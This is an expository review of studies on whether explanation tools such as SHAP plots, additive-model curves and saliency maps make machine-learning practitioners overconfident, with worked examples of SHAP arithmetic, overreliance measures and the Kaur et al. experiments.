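# Evidence that explanation tools make expert users overconfident in models

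## Explanation tools and how overconfidence is measured

An explanation tool is software that shows which inputs, rules or internal parts a machine-learning model's output depended on. For example, if a model estimates that someone in a census has a 65% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, the tool might show that age and education account for most of that estimate. Developers use such tools to look for faults before they release a model. Doctors, judges and other professionals can use them to decide whether to follow a model's recommendation in a particular case. AI safety researchers use related tools to study language models. These include sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and attribution graphs. SAE features are directions in a model's internal activity that a second network has found and that are active on few inputs. Attribution graphs are diagrams of how such features influenced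 one another as the model produced an output.

A good explanation tool would raise people's trust in sound outputs and lower it in faulty ones. In several experiments, however, people who were shown an explanation accepted a flawed model or felt sure of a wrong interpretation of it. Overconfidence here means being surer of a model, or of one's understanding of it, than one's accuracy warrants. Measuring it takes care because the tools display different things and because "trust" in this literature can refer to several quantities that do not rise and fall together.

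### Post hoc explanations and glass-box models

Builders can choose a glass-box model, one simple enough for people to read its workings directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Or they can train whatever model predicts best, even if it is too complex to read (a black box), and have a second program compute an explanation afterward, called a post hoc explanation. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated every explanation as a model in its own right. They wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a complex model needs a simpler one that approximates it.

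*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation that approximates a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect approximation would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong on one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which. It may also reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model has no race input.

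Rudin advises using glass-box models for high-stakes decisions, and on tabular data they are often nearly as accurate as black-box models. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) tested a generalized additive model (GAM), a glass-box model that adds up one curve per input feature, on a standard income dataset. The GAM and a leading black-box method both scored 0.928 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 is chance. Another black-box method scored 0.903.

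Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, called readability "merely a claim" until it is verified. Their example was attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words it has read. Some researchers had treated attention weights as readable by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. Even when a glass-box model is readable, people can misinterpret it.

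### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a post hoc tool for explaining single predictions. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members, treating the input features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) chose SHAP for their study of data scientists, *From Curiosity to Caution*, partly because it is still widely used.

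In words, the rule runs like this. Start from the model's average prediction, as if nothing were known about the person. Reveal the person's features one at a time and note how far each reveal moves the prediction. Repeat for every possible order of revealing them. A feature's SHAP value is its average move. In symbols, the value φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

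Here F is the full set of features, S is a set of already revealed features that excludes i, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features, age and education, the income model predicts a 0.25 chance of a high income when neither is known, 0.35 with age alone, 0.45 with education alone and 0.65 with both. Adding age first raises the prediction by 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.35. Adding it second raises the prediction by 0.20, from 0.45 to 0.65. Age's SHAP value is the average of the two increases, 0.15. Education raises the prediction by 0.20 when added first and by 0.30 when added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The two SHAP values add up to 0.40, the difference between the starting prediction of 0.25 and the final prediction of 0.65.

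Lundberg and Lee called this adding-up property local accuracy. They proved that only one additive way of assigning credit has this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

People can still misread the number despite the proof. In the example, age contributes 0.10 by itself, and the two features together add 0.10 more than they do separately. The rule splits this bonus evenly between them, which gives age 0.15. A reader could mistake that value for what age contributes by itself, or for how far the prediction would fall if age became unknown, which is 0.20. Someone who sees only the two final values cannot tell that there was a bonus. The software also has to estimate the values, because the number of sets S doubles with each added feature, and some common shortcuts assume that the features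 are independent, which age and education are not.

### GAM curves and heatmaps

A GAM needs no such stand-in, because its plots are the model. Nori and colleagues write it as g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve for one feature, and g is a fixed function that converts the expected outcome, such as a probability, into the total on the right. To make a prediction, the software reads the height of each curve at the person's value and adds the heights. In one of their plots, the curve for age rises markedly between 20 and 50, so a reader can see that the model gives a 50-year-old a higher chance than an otherwise identical 20-year-old. Their version can also include terms for pairs of features, which capture bonuses like the one in the income example but add more plots to read. The curves show what the model learned from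 its data, not necessarily what is true of incomes.

The usual explanation tool for images is a heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions that most influenced a model's output. The simplest kind computes, for each pixel, how much the score for a given label would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does the calculation at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A heatmap shows which regions mattered but not how the model used them. Rudin printed two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially alike, but a reader who sees only the husky map will probably find it reassuring.

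### Fidelity and plausibility

Explanations reassure people through their plausibility, which is how reasonable they look, whether or not they are true of the model. Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines it as 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the average error when explanation E is used in place of black box B. With the simplest error measure, L is the share of cases on which E and B disagree.

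Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the clearest demonstration that a heatmap's appearance can mislead, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the heatmaps at each step. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in this test. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw crisp outlines, did not, however badly the network had degraded. Maps from these two methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

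Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a black box and still mislead. This can happen, as in Rudin's rearrest example, because an explanation can leave out a feature that people would object to and reproduce its effect with correlated features. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore use a broader term, faithfulness, for whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and treat fidelity as one test of it.

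Recent work supports separating plausibility from fidelity. In experiments with planted shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training methods that made explanations more plausible improved fidelity less consistently, and that one method made models more robust to the shortcut while lowering fidelity. (Its fidelity score came from altering the inputs, so it is related but not identical to the definition above.) The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

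A heatmap method can also pass the randomization test and still be of little use for catching mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*) evaluated two chest X-ray models at the hospital where they were trained and at two others. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomization test in 2018, landed on the finding at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The team then added a measure of how much the heatmap concentrated on the relevant anatomy to an error detector that had used only the model's confidence. This never raised the detector's score by more than 0.011, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above.

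Better decisions with an explanation tool show that the tool is useful, but they don't show whether its explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and distrust the highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

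### What the studies measure

Stated trust is a rating of the model, usually on a questionnaire. Stated confidence is a rating of how sure people are of their own answer. Both are attitudes and are easy to collect. Reliance is the behaviour of following a model's output in one's own decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that attitudes and reliance can differ, since someone may follow a system to save time or effort without having a high opinion of it. Overreliance is following an output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one when it is right.

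Accuracy can also mean two things. Accuracy of the final decision is how often the person, with the model's help, gets the case right. Accuracy about the model is how often the person correctly answers questions about what the model does, such as which change to an input would flip a prediction. A doctor needs to make accurate decisions, while a developer or auditor looking for a model's faults needs to be accurate about the model. A study that reports only one kind provides little evidence about the other.

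Decision accuracy is the most common of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right times. Sixteen reported decision accuracy and 13 reported overreliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowdworkers, which seriously limits the review's evidence about experts.

Reliance is hard to measure because people can agree with a model without following it. If a radiologist and a model both call a scan clear, the radiologist may have reached that conclusion independently. Most of the reviewed experiments therefore have people answer first, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise. This design gives no information about reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts out right,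 sees wrong advice and switches. Other researchers count every wrong output that a person ends up agreeing with, including cases the person would have got wrong alone, so overreliance rates from different studies are often not comparable.

The answer-first design may also reduce the overreliance it is used to measure. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a known remedy, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that helped. Experiments built this way could well understate how much people over-rely when the output is on the screen from the start.

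### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each output and gives a final answer. Because there are only two answers, a person who rejects a wrong output gets the question right. The table uses the broader count, in which any agreement with a wrong output is overreliance.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right outputs (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
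| Follows wrong outputs (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Rejects wrong outputs (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 80 | 82 |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |

The person accepts more outputs overall, gaining six cases where the output is right and losing four where it is wrong, so accuracy rises by two points while overreliance rises by twenty. If a study reported only final accuracy, the explanations would look like a modest success.

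Yet the person has become worse at telling good outputs from bad. Without explanations, the person follows right outputs 87.5% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time, a gap of 37.5 points. With explanations, the gap is 25 points. Accuracy rises only because the model is right so often. If the model were right on only half the cases and the person followed right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, the person would score about 69 without explanations and about 63 with them. The two scores are equal when the model is right roughly 73% of the time. The number of wrong outputs an experimenter puts in the test therefore partly determines whether explanations appear to help. And if the wrong outputs are the dangerous ones, such as missed tumours, the harm from following four more of them may outweigh the benefit of getting six other cases right.

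### Why a no-tool control matters

Researchers need a no-tool control, a comparison group that does the same task without the explanation tool, to separate the tool's effect from people's tendency to follow recommendations even without explanations. The same person followed 70% of wrong outputs with explanations and 50% without them. If the researchers had run only the right-hand column, they would have reported just the 70%, and readers would have blamed the explanations for it.

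Naqvi and colleagues had 23 data scientists explore a dataset with SHAP available and then answer ten questions about the data and the model. The 12 experts got 74.2% right and rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7, while the 11 novices got 80.9% right and rated theirs at 5.95. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so the difference between experts and novices could easily be due to chance. The experts may have been overconfident, but a rating on a seven-point scale can't be directly compared with a percentage of correct answers. The study also can't establish whether SHAP increased confidence, because nobody did the task without it. *Interpreting Interpretability*, an influential 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, has the same limitation because every data scientist in it had a tool.

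In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups. Four groups had some kind of explanation tool, and the fifth had an ordinary workflow without one. All five answered the same questions about the data and the model, so the researchers could attribute differences in accuracy between the fifth group and the others to the tools.

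What the control group sees also matters. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment in which the control group also got a passage of text, but theirs only restated the AI's verdict and certainty. If the control group had seen a blank space instead, any effect might have come from having something to read.

With a proper control group, higher acceptance of wrong outputs among people who saw explanations means that the explanations increased overreliance. Equal acceptance means that the explanations failed to reduce overreliance, but it is not evidence that they did harm. Measuring whether people are confident but wrong about what a tool shows requires a different comparison, because the control group never sees the tool's output. Researchers have to compare what people believe about a plot with what it actually displays. A control group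 helps only with questions that people can also answer without the tool.

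## Data scientists reading SHAP and additive-model plots

In 2020 Kaur and colleagues made this comparison with working data scientists, using data that the team had deliberately corrupted. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work and found six that recurred, five of them faults in data. The team built all six problems into a task, watched 11 people attempt it with an explanation tool, and then surveyed 197 practitioners. They registered the planned comparisons before analysing any answers.

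### A spike at age 38

The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the high earners, the team replaced the recorded age with 38, the average age in the data. Data scientists often fill in missing values with an average, which biases the data when the missing values fall mostly in one group.

In an invented sample of 1,000 people, 250 are high earners, making more than $50,000. Of the 25 people aged 38, 8 are high earners, about a third. Changing the ages of 25 other high earners to 38 doubles the group to 50, of whom 33, about two thirds, are high earners. A model trained on these records learns that 38-year-olds are far more likely to be high earners than people aged 37 or 39, and its plot for age spikes at 38. The plot describes the model accurately, so to catch the error in the data, a reader has to question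 why earnings would jump at a single age.

Each of the 11 participants had a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, a trained model and one tool. Six used a GAM and its curves, and five used SHAP plots of a black-box model that was about as accurate. They answered ten questions, six of which directed them to the features or cases with the problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
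|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Data that has gone out of date | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employment, treated as different | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four arbitrary bands | 3 |
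| Too few cases to learn from | 20 wrong predictions as the only guide to improving the model | 8 |

The scoring was generous because any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests, counted as noticing a problem. Even so, people noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. The two that most people caught could also be noticed with the least help from the plots. For example, someone could doubt a 1994 model without looking at a curve. The group had 44 chances to notice the four faults planted in the data and noticed something in 11 of them.

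Meanwhile, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One GAM user saw that age 38 had the largest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user, who gave a confidence rating of 7, went back to the data, compared averages and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the comparison used the same corrupted records as the model, so its agreement with SHAP did not show that the data were sound.

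The difference between 2.5 out of 6 and 5.6 out of 7 doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The rating was about understanding the plots, and the GAM user who accepted the spike had read the plot correctly. The user's mistake was to rely on that reading instead of investigating the data, which matters a lot to anyone who hopes to use these tools to find faults.

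One SHAP user, however, could not work out how the tool calculated its values, wanted to go back over every answer, and came to doubt that the software explained anything.

### Plots with the wrong feature names

The survey gives better evidence of misreading. Kaur and colleagues recruited people through company mailing lists and social media and randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups saw the original plots (49 people with the GAM and 51 with SHAP). The other two saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names (51 with the GAM and 46 with SHAP), so that the features that contributed least appeared as the most important, and the reverse, in both the overall rankings and the explanations of single predictions.

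The rearranged names lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but had no detectable effect on their confidence that the explanations were reasonable or on their ratings of whether the model was ready to deploy. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across the survey, 18.3% gave the model a low deployment rating, 14.2% gave it a neutral one, and the other two thirds or so leaned towards deploying it. One person with rearranged SHAP plots interpreted the false ranking as describing a college-educated, married, full-time worker and found that it made sense.

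Participants noticed that something was wrong with the model but mostly did not act on it. However, with groups of about 50, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the rearranged names on willingness to deploy. The deployment question was also hypothetical, so nobody would be held responsible for a bad model.

Reading accuracy also did not differ between true and rearranged plots. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the survey used questions such as which feature ranked third according to the explanation, and a person can answer those correctly from a rearranged plot.

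GAM users answered those questions more accurately than SHAP users, were more confident in their understanding, and reported less mental effort. They also doubted the model more than SHAP users did when the names were wrong. This is some evidence in favour of glass-box models, but each tool came with its own model and its own style of plot, so better plot design could account for some of the advantage.

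### What people thought the axes meant

The team also asked respondents to describe the plots' axes in their own words. One axis of every plot showed a score, which was the feature's contribution to a prediction, or an average of such contributions when the plot covered many predictions. The researchers sorted the descriptions of that axis as follows.

| Plot | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
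|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Plot for one feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Overall ranking of features | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

People in the last column often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income class. The third column is harder to judge, because someone who types "SHAP value" into a box during a 44-minute online survey may know more than that and just want to finish. But about half the respondents gave descriptions that were plainly wrong, even after the team had offered them a tutorial. This is the study's most direct evidence that practitioners misunderstand what these plots display.

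People who read the plots more accurately were generally more confident that they understood them (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately, had a lower opinion of the model and gave it lower deployment ratings. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that practitioners are not uniformly overconfident.

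The lack of a no-tool control matters most for the deployment ratings. Some respondents justified deployment by the model's performance figures and their own experience with such figures, so they might have approved it without seeing an explanation. Another limit is that all 11 observed participants came from one company. The survey reached a wider group, but respondents saw only the output of commands that people in the first study had run and could not test their own suspicions.

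### A bank, and a later look at experts

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the observed part of the study with ten data scientists at the bank ING, using data on applicants for credit secured on their homes. Baghele planted the same kind of spike, this time by writing the average value, 78 months, into a feature about the length of applicants' credit files.

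Nine of the ten noticed it, compared with four of 11 in the original. A gap this wide would rarely occur by chance, even in samples this small. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since bank staff look for anomalies in credit data as part of their job. The procedure may also explain some of it, because participants answered aloud instead of typing and so probably mentioned doubts they would not have bothered to write down.

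The two studies otherwise agree. Between one and four people noticed each of the other six problems on Baghele's list, and participants again noticed about two problems each on average. They rated their confidence in understanding the explanations at 4.91 out of 7 but their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85, so confidence in reading a plot does not necessarily lead to approval of the model. Participants complained of low accuracy, of not being able to see how features were correlated, and of explanations they did not fully understand. Some wanted to check with colleagues on the business side before deploying the model.

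The comparison of experts and novices by Naqvi and colleagues turned up a different kind of misreading. Several experts saw outputs that looked biased by a few unusual records and took this as evidence against SHAP, when the fault lay in the data or the model. Only two experts kept the tool and the faults apart and saw that SHAP had given them a way of finding the problem. The rest were, in effect, blaming the plot for a spike that was really there. Novices tended to err the other way and treated SHAP's output as the truth about the data. (All the participants were between 21 and 30, so "expert" is relative here.)

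Neither follow-up had a no-tool control. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did, but its participants review cases rather than build models. In 3,735 reviews, 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, judged whether cases were risky. Every case came with a model's score. Some also came with a bar chart of SHAP-style values, calculated in one of eight ways that differ in how they treat a feature as unknown. The same analysts worked with and without explanations, and the researchers adjusted statistically for case difficulty and analyst experience.

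None of the eight versions made the analysts more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident in their decisions. The authors describe this as a warning of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. Their main result does not fully support that reading, because an analyst can feel surer of a decision without having changed it. The result is evidence of unearned confidence, which the 2020 study could not isolate, but it leaves open whether the analysts accepted more wrong scores.

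### When two explanations disagree

Participants in all these studies had one explanation tool at a time, but many data scientists use several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used such tools regularly. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

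Almost all of the data scientists (24) thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They compared the top features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

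|top-k features of explanation A ∩ top-k features of explanation B| / k

If two explanations each list five top features and have three in common, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A stricter version, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. The team applied six popular methods to models trained on four datasets. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Disagreement also tended to grow with the number of features. But two methods that divide a photograph into large regions ranked those regions almost identically.

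The researchers showed 25 practitioners, about half from industry and half from universities, pairs of explanations for a model that predicted a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP, a general-purpose way of estimating SHAP values, 66.7% of the time. They picked one of the gradient-based methods 7% of the time.

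Their reasons had little to do with the particular case. In 33% of their answers, they cited a method's theory, its stability or how recently its paper was published. In 23%, they said that SHAP and LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single case, were the usual choice for tabular data. In another 32%, they preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition. People who choose this way will tend to discard an explanation that might have revealed a strange model.

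People often cite the paper for the claim that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all. That figure is based on the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two would measure something like fidelity. The finding is believable, but reporting it as a percentage makes it look much firmer than it is.

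It is also unclear whether these people faced a fair choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many methods disagree because they calculate different quantities, so their disagreement is to be expected. In the income example from earlier, three methods could credit age with 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and all three would be correct. The paper advises checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then comparing how each treats a missing feature. A disagreement is not very informative until those checks are done. On this view, a reader who just picks a favourite method never finds out which quantity it calculates.

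In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants generally read the plots correctly. When asked about something a plot did not show, they seldom said that it was missing and instead worked out an answer. Four of the nine used SHAP values to predict what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that features with negative SHAP values were too low and should be increased. But a negative SHAP value for the number of missed payments does not mean that the number is too low.

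The researchers then showed participants three types of explanation side by side, which together covered every question. This did not reliably help. One participant had wrongly inferred feature importance from the steepness of some curves, found that the SHAP values gave a similar ranking, and took the match as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that supplied the right plot on request also often failed to correct the original mistake. In an online experiment with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues had success with a chatbot that first explained why the plot in front of the user could not answer their question and then offered one that could. The participants were lay people, so it is unclear whether the same correction would work on data scientists, who may have spent years reading plots their own way.

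## Practitioners who answered less accurately with the tools than without them

In their 2024 experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur and colleagues added the missing control group, which had no explanation tools. They preregistered ten hypotheses and tested 119 machine-learning practitioners, who averaged a little over three years of practice. Those with the tools answered questions about the data and the model less accurately than those without them.

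### Five groups and five kinds of answer

Participants worked in an online notebook with a trained model and the altered census data from the 2020 study. One group of 25 had a black-box model and no explanation tool. A second group of 24 had a GAM and its curves, and a third group of 25 had SHAP plots of a black-box model. A fourth group of 22 used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM, and a fifth group of 23 used Google's What-If Tool with SHAP values. Both tools are interactive dashboards that let users filter the data, edit one person's details and see how the prediction changes.

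Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions: which feature they would drop, which age range was most likely to have a high income, what the model predicted for one person, why its prediction for another person was wrong, and which change would flip a prediction.

The team expected static plots to lower accuracy because of bounded rationality, an idea that Herbert Simon set out in 1955. On this view, people reason sensibly but with limited information and mental capacity, so they satisfice, which means they accept an answer that is good enough without comparing every option. Someone ordering dinner may pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu, and will usually like it. Satisficing leads to mistakes when people judge "good enough" by a poor test, such as whether an answer fits the most conspicuous bar in a chart.

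To detect satisficing, the researchers wrote five types of answer for every question. The table shows the answers they wrote for the question of what the model predicted for one person and why. Participants with tools saw a chart of how much each feature contributed, with the prediction cropped out.

| Type of answer | Answer offered | Correct? | Sign of satisficing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Over $50,000, because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones | Yes | No |
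| Plausible and accurate | Over $50,000, because this person's values are ones that raise income in the plots for single features | Yes | Yes |
| Visually plausible | $50,000 or less, because the intercept is strongly negative | No | Yes |
| Plausible by rule of thumb | $50,000 or less, because the person has never married | No | Yes |
| Inaccurate | $50,000 or less, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones | No | No |

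The intercept is the constant the model starts from before it adds any feature. A reader who looks only at the intercept's bar and doesn't add up the others will choose the answer that looks plausible.

### A gap of 17 points

| | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
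| Reported effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The paper describes people with tools as "17% less accurate". That figure is in percentage points. The four tool groups averaged 42.3% correct, about 17 points below the group without a tool, which means they gave 28% fewer correct answers. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 24 points.

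More worryingly, all four tool groups scored within about four percentage points of what guessing would produce. Two of the five answers to each question count as correct, so a person who picked at random would score 40% on average. The paper does not discuss this comparison. Readers can also work out from the published counts which types of answer people chose.

| | No tool | Four tool groups together | Random guessing |
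|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 55.2% | 25.3% | 20% |
| Plausible and accurate | 4.0% | 17.0% | 20% |
| Plausible but wrong (both types) | 35.2% | 42.6% | 40% |
| Inaccurate | 5.6% | 15.1% | 20% |

Kaur and colleagues treat the rise in plausible answers, from 39% without a tool to 60% with one, as a sign of satisficing, but guessing would also give 60% because three of the five options are plausible. The tempting wrong answers account for less than half of the lost accuracy, since they rose by about seven points while those designed not to tempt anyone rose by nearly ten. As Kaur and colleagues stress, a satisficer in Simon's sense applies a standard; such a person does not choose at random.

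The GAM group is a partial exception. Its members chose the fully accurate answer 32.5% of the time and the inaccurate one 10% of the time, so they learned something from the curves. The mix of answers in the SHAP and What-If groups is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Participants' comments fit the satisficing explanation better than the counts do. People with static plots felt they had understood everything quickly, and some said the plots agreed with common sense. The drop in accuracy is still much better established than this explanation for it.

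Nobody in this experiment had to follow or reject a model's recommendation, so it measures accuracy about the data and the model, not overreliance.

### Dashboards took more effort and did not help

The researchers' four predictions about dashboard users were all wrong. They had hoped that interactive tools would hold people's attention, and they expected dashboard users to spend longer than the group without a tool, find the work easier, need fewer hints and answer more accurately. Dashboard users instead reported clearly more effort than people with static plots and opened more than twice as many hints. They finished just as fast and scored no better.

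One of the five questions was which change would flip a prediction. Dashboard users could in principle make each change and see the new prediction, so low scores suggest that they did not find or did not use the feature that would have helped them most. Participants complained of too many colours, words and switches, and of needing too many clicks for one small change. Some ended up using the dashboards only to confirm what they already assumed.

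Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) found a similar result on a different task in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. They asked 18 machine-learning experts, mostly graduate students, to accept or reject a model's identifications of birds, half of which were wrong. The experts were right 72.7% of the time with a fixed explanation, and 73.6% of the time when they could also choose which parts of the photograph the model should use and see its new answer. The difference was well within chance.

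The experts accepted about 40% of the model's wrong identifications whether or not the explanations were interactive, so interactivity did not reduce overreliance. They accepted 47% of wrong identifications when the model repeated its answer after their change, and 35% when it switched to the correct bird. The experts may have taken a repeated mistake as confirmation, although the birds in the two sets of cases may also have differed in difficulty. Everyone in the study had some explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations in general helped.

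Later work is more favourable to interactivity. The 24 participants in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) found that interactive explanations of image models gave them more control and quicker access to what they needed, though some of the controls were overwhelming. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants rated interactive displays of a language model's reasoning above plain text for understanding it and finding errors. The 2024 experiment used crowded dashboards, so its results may not apply to simpler interactive tools.

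### Confidence and experience

People without a tool were less confident in their answers and in their setup than people with one, and more cautious about using the data and the model in the real world. The paper describes these differences without testing them statistically, but they are consistent with overconfidence because the groups with tools were more confident and less often right.

Across all 119 people, those who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate. The correlation was weak (−0.25), with confidence accounting for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Some of it may just reflect the difference between groups, since the people without a tool were both more accurate and less confident. The researchers would need the correlation within the tool groups to show that less confident tool users were more accurate. They present these analyses as exploratory,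 meant only to suggest hypotheses.

In the 2020 survey, by contrast, the more accurate readers were the more confident ones. Both results can be true. Participants in the survey only had to read facts off a plot, and people may have a fair sense of whether they can do that. Working out what a model would do is harder, and an easily read plot may make it seem easier than it is.

Neither time spent in machine learning nor familiarity with explanation tools predicted the main signs of satisficing. People who had spent more hours with such tools chose the visually plausible wrong answers slightly less often, but this experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Those with a more accurate idea of what their tool could do also made fewer of these errors. Practice may therefore teach people not to choose the most obvious bar without making them more thorough overall.

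### Was it the tools or the lost effort?

The group without a tool still had some access to explanations. Its members could open a hint for each question, and the hint for the question in the table above was the explanation chart. They also had code for ranking the features and computing the numbers behind the single-feature plots, plus a link to software that explains individual predictions. Some of them used that software. In practice, the experiment compared people who received finished explanations with people who had to ask for them or build them, so it is much stronger evidence against ready-made plots than against explanations in general.

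The extra work done by people without a tool may well have helped them answer more accurately. They spent far longer on the questions than dashboard users did, and more of them read documentation and wrote code. Perceived effort can't fully explain the difference, because dashboard users reported at least as much effort and opened as many hints. No group had both a tool and a reason to write code, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by the plots from the benefit of the work they replaced.

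The time difference is also less precise than "five times" suggests. The group without a tool took 19.7 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 17.3, so a few people who left the survey open could have raised the average considerably. The paper's averages and standard deviations for time also imply a much stronger statistical result than the one it reports, though its accuracy figures are consistent with the reported result for accuracy.

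The fraud-review experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues helps here because the explanations did not replace any of the analysts' work. The analysts used the same screen with or without an explanation chart, and typical review times with a chart were the same or slightly longer. Their accuracy did not detectably fall, but three of the eight chart versions increased the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half.

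One would expect this pattern if lost work caused most of the accuracy gap in 2024 and the explanations themselves raised confidence. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the analysts were deciding cases, while the practitioners were answering questions about a model. The fraud study could also have missed a moderate loss of accuracy with any one version.

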